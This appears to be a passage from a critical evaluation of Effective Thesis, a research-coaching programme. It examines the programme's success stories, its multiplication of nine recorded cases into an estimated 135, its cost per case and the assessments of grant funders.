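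Koen Schoenmakers found GPI's research agenda on the Effective Thesis website and wrote an undergraduate philosophy thesis on a topic from it. Schoenmakers first read about Megan Palmer's lab at Stanford after exploring the same website, and joined it during a later master's in health and social psychology. The first project there was only indirectly about biosecurity, but Schoenmakers later worked on the subject with the same researchers and received a grant for it from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA. Schoenmakers then left biosecurity for a PhD in moral psychology at Harvard with Joshua Greene, whose January 2023 CV lists Schoenmakers as a current graduate student (Greene, 2023).

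Schoenmakers thought the Stanford post had helped with admission to Harvard, so Effective Thesis may have had a lasting influence on this career, even though Schoenmakers did not stay in biosecurity. The published account credits the website and mentions no coaching call, which makes it weak evidence for coaching but good evidence that the site's reading lists can matter.

Schoenmakers also said that Effective Thesis had probably helped in the interviews for the Stanford post, but that the effect on the world was hard to judge because "I don't know which candidate I beat out". Internships and fellowships have few places, so when a coach helps one student get in, another usually misses out, and the gain is only the difference between the two. This problem affects many of the other cases. Of the 15 new cases in 2022, eight involved internships, jobs or other research opportunities and four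 involved funding. The problem matters much less for the eight that involved a research direction or topic, because one student can write about pandemics without taking the subject away from another.

### Success stories without a before and after

Stephen Casper is probably the best example of an AI safety researcher on Effective Thesis' list of success stories. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, he studied how an AI player with access to another's internal workings can learn to exploit it. He graduated from Harvard in 2021 and began a PhD at MIT that September, working on the vulnerabilities of neural networks and on tools for understanding them. His entry on the list gives the thesis title and a sentence on its relevance to AI safety. It does not mention what he planned before the coaching or what the coach added, so it is no evidence that coaching led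 to this career.

On its impact page, Effective Thesis makes bolder claims about some other theses. It credits Silvana Hultsch's thesis on moral uncertainty with influencing policy-making in international organisations, and reports that participants in international discussions have cited Jia Yuan's work on autonomous weapons. It does not name an organisation, document or meeting in either case, so readers cannot check the claims.

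### Which students make the list

By July 2021 the list had 36 cases, 11 of them added in the previous year. According to Effective Thesis, half of the students mentioned an effect on their thesis topic, 39% mentioned connections, 29% mentioned a change in their longer-term research focus, and 22% mentioned an internship or similar opportunity. Students could mention several benefits. Topic choice ranks higher here than in the 2022 survey.

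| Research area | Share of the 36 cases | Share of all applicants up to mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Global priorities research | 28% | 7% |
| AI governance/policy | 14% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 11% | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 8% | 3% |
| Improving institutional decision-making | 6% | 3% |
| AI safety/governance | 3% | 9% |

Most areas have a larger share of the cases than of the applicants, partly because staff knew the research area of more of the students on the list. The exception is "AI safety/governance", with one student. A share equal to that among applicants would have meant about three, but with only 36 cases the difference could easily be chance. The ten students in global priorities research are harder to explain by chance. One likely reason is that GPI had published an agenda from which a philosophy or economics student could take a question directly. Schoenmakers and at least one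 other philosophy undergraduate among the published stories started from it.

None of the 36 was new to EA when applying, although 26% of all applicants were. For complete newcomers, the list therefore doesn't support Janku's view that coaching adds most outside the movement. Perhaps few newcomers changed direction, or staff rarely heard from them or rarely judged their paths promising.

Even among these students, only 30% were known to be on track for a research career a year after their thesis deadline or graduation, compared with 18% of all applicants. Staff did not know the outcome for another 20% of these students, and the rest had presumably left research or not yet reached the one-year mark.

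### From nine cases to 135

By June 2022 staff had recorded nine short-term cases among people who had applied for help in the previous 12 months. Effective Thesis then estimated how many cases it could not see. About a fifth of its more active users had answered the survey, so staff multiplied by five. Only a third of the people helped that year had reached their thesis deadline, so they multiplied by three:

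$$9 \times 5 \times 3 = 135$$

To estimate how many of the 135 short-term cases would last, staff looked at 36 earlier ones (31 they had already reported and five they discovered later). Of these, 19 (53%) had become long-term cases. Applying that rate to the 135 gives an estimated 71 long-term cases. The organisation had spent about $160,000 over the year, or roughly $1,200 for each short-term case and $2,250 for each long-term one.

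Each student added to or removed from the original nine changes the total by 15. Rounding also affects the total, since the unrounded rates of 21.6% and 33% give about 126 cases.

Multiplying by five assumes that high-impact cases were as common among non-respondents to the survey as among respondents. This contradicts the organisation's 2021 guess that it had done little for non-respondents. If that guess is right, the counts should not be multiplied, which leaves 27 short-term cases at about $5,900 each and 14 lasting ones at about $11,000 each.

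Another problem with multiplying by three is that it treats many people as not yet surveyed when staff had already asked them. Staff explained that people receive the form only at their thesis deadline, so the other two-thirds had not yet had a chance to report anything. But the 2022 survey went to everyone who had used a service that year. By the organisation's counts, that included 216 coaching applicants whose deadlines were still to come, and more than half of the coaching applicants who replied had not submitted a thesis. The logic student appears to have rated the programme while still studying for the master's. Some increase is still reasonable, because students who answered early may benefit later.

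| Method | Short-term cases | Cost of each | Lasting cases | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 135 | $1,200 | 71 | $2,250 |
| Without the factor of three | 45 | $3,600 | 24 | $6,700 |
| Without the factor of five | 27 | $5,900 | 14 | $11,000 |
| Recorded cases only | 9 | $17,800 | 5 | $34,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that staff had already found every case. The first is almost certainly too optimistic.

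The conversion rate is a smaller concern. The students discovered later were on the list because the effects had lasted, so including them raises the rate. Of the 31 cases staff had recorded beforehand, 15 lasted (48%), and using that rate would reduce the 71 to about 65. But some of the 31 may have been too recent to qualify as long-term, so their rate could still rise.

### Can 135 cases be "a few"?

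If all 135 were coaching applicants, as the evaluation suggests at one point, they would make up 46% of the 294 who applied that year. But the nine original cases could have come through any of the organisation's services, and 135 is 27% of the 501 people who applied for at least one service. Either share is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small number of cases produce most of the impact. The 36 cases recorded by mid-2021 were 7% of the roughly 500 coaching applicants.

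The estimate also conflicts with the reason for keeping the list, which was to serve as a proxy for most of the impact. If the estimate is right, staff had recorded only nine of the year's 135 short-term cases, too few for the list to be a good proxy. It seems more likely that the list does capture most of the impact and the estimate is too high, because the students whom the programme helped most had the strongest reasons to stay in touch, as staff themselves believed.

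Effective Thesis acknowledged that 135 was "perhaps still a bit inflated", since people it had helped were more likely to reply. Staff could not tell how much lower the figure should be and left that to the reader, but they did not think the bias undermined the overall picture. They also argued that the true cost per case was somewhat lower than they had calculated, because some people use the website without contacting the organisation. They cited Karolina Sarek, who discovered Charity Science Health through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. This argument is reasonable for the organisation as a whole, but people who never apply for coaching are not evidence that it works.

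### Is it still cheap?

Effective Thesis suggested that each lasting case might add a couple of years of research on a pressing problem, worth at least ten times what it cost. Even at $11,000 a case, two years of research would cost about $5,600 a year, far less than a researcher's salary, so the programme looks cheap on that comparison even without the factor of five.

But salaries are a poor measure of the benefit. Most of these students would probably have become researchers anyway, so coaching adds only the extra value of their research over what they would otherwise have done. Effective Thesis did not try to estimate this difference, which could be very large if a pure mathematician makes progress on a neglected problem, or close to zero if the new topic leads nowhere.

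The $160,000 was also unusually low, because the organisation had paid low salaries and no benefits for the first three months. It expected to need $316,200 the following year to run much the same services and some new workshops. The cost per case would nearly double unless the number of cases rose.

### What funders thought

Three grant reports give an outside view of the programme, though all come from funds within the EA movement. The EA Meta Fund's *July 2019* (2019) explains a grant of $10,000. The fund managers liked the idea because an experienced researcher needed to spend only one to three hours on a student who would then do about 300 hours of research. They were also impressed that Janku had recruited 44 coaches, since most coaching projects struggle to find good ones. They too expected a few cases to account for most of the impact, and thought the best so far were would-be researchers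 who had moved to a much more important topic mainly because of the programme. Even so, they expected to gain more from learning whether the idea worked than from the grant's direct effects.

A year later the managers were less keen on paying for a full-time leader. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020) records $20,000 as an "exit grant", which gave Janku six months to hand the project over to volunteers or find other funders. The managers still thought well of many aspects of the project, but thought a network of volunteers might run it better than a single paid manager.

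In 2021 the same fund changed course and gave $239,200, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. In *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), Michael Aird, who assessed the application, called the programme's work and impact so far "decent but not amazing". Aird considered the record reasonable for such a small budget and the plans "pretty good", and made any further support depend on progress. Grants were common in that round, as the fund approved 71% of the applications it fully considered.

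Aird's verdict is the most useful of the three because it covers four years of work and came from someone who had no need to promote the programme. Aird gave it before the estimate of 135 cases was made, and was later one of three outside commenters on that estimate. The fund managers based their published reasons on the programme's plans, costs and reported results, and did not describe checking for themselves what the students went on to do.
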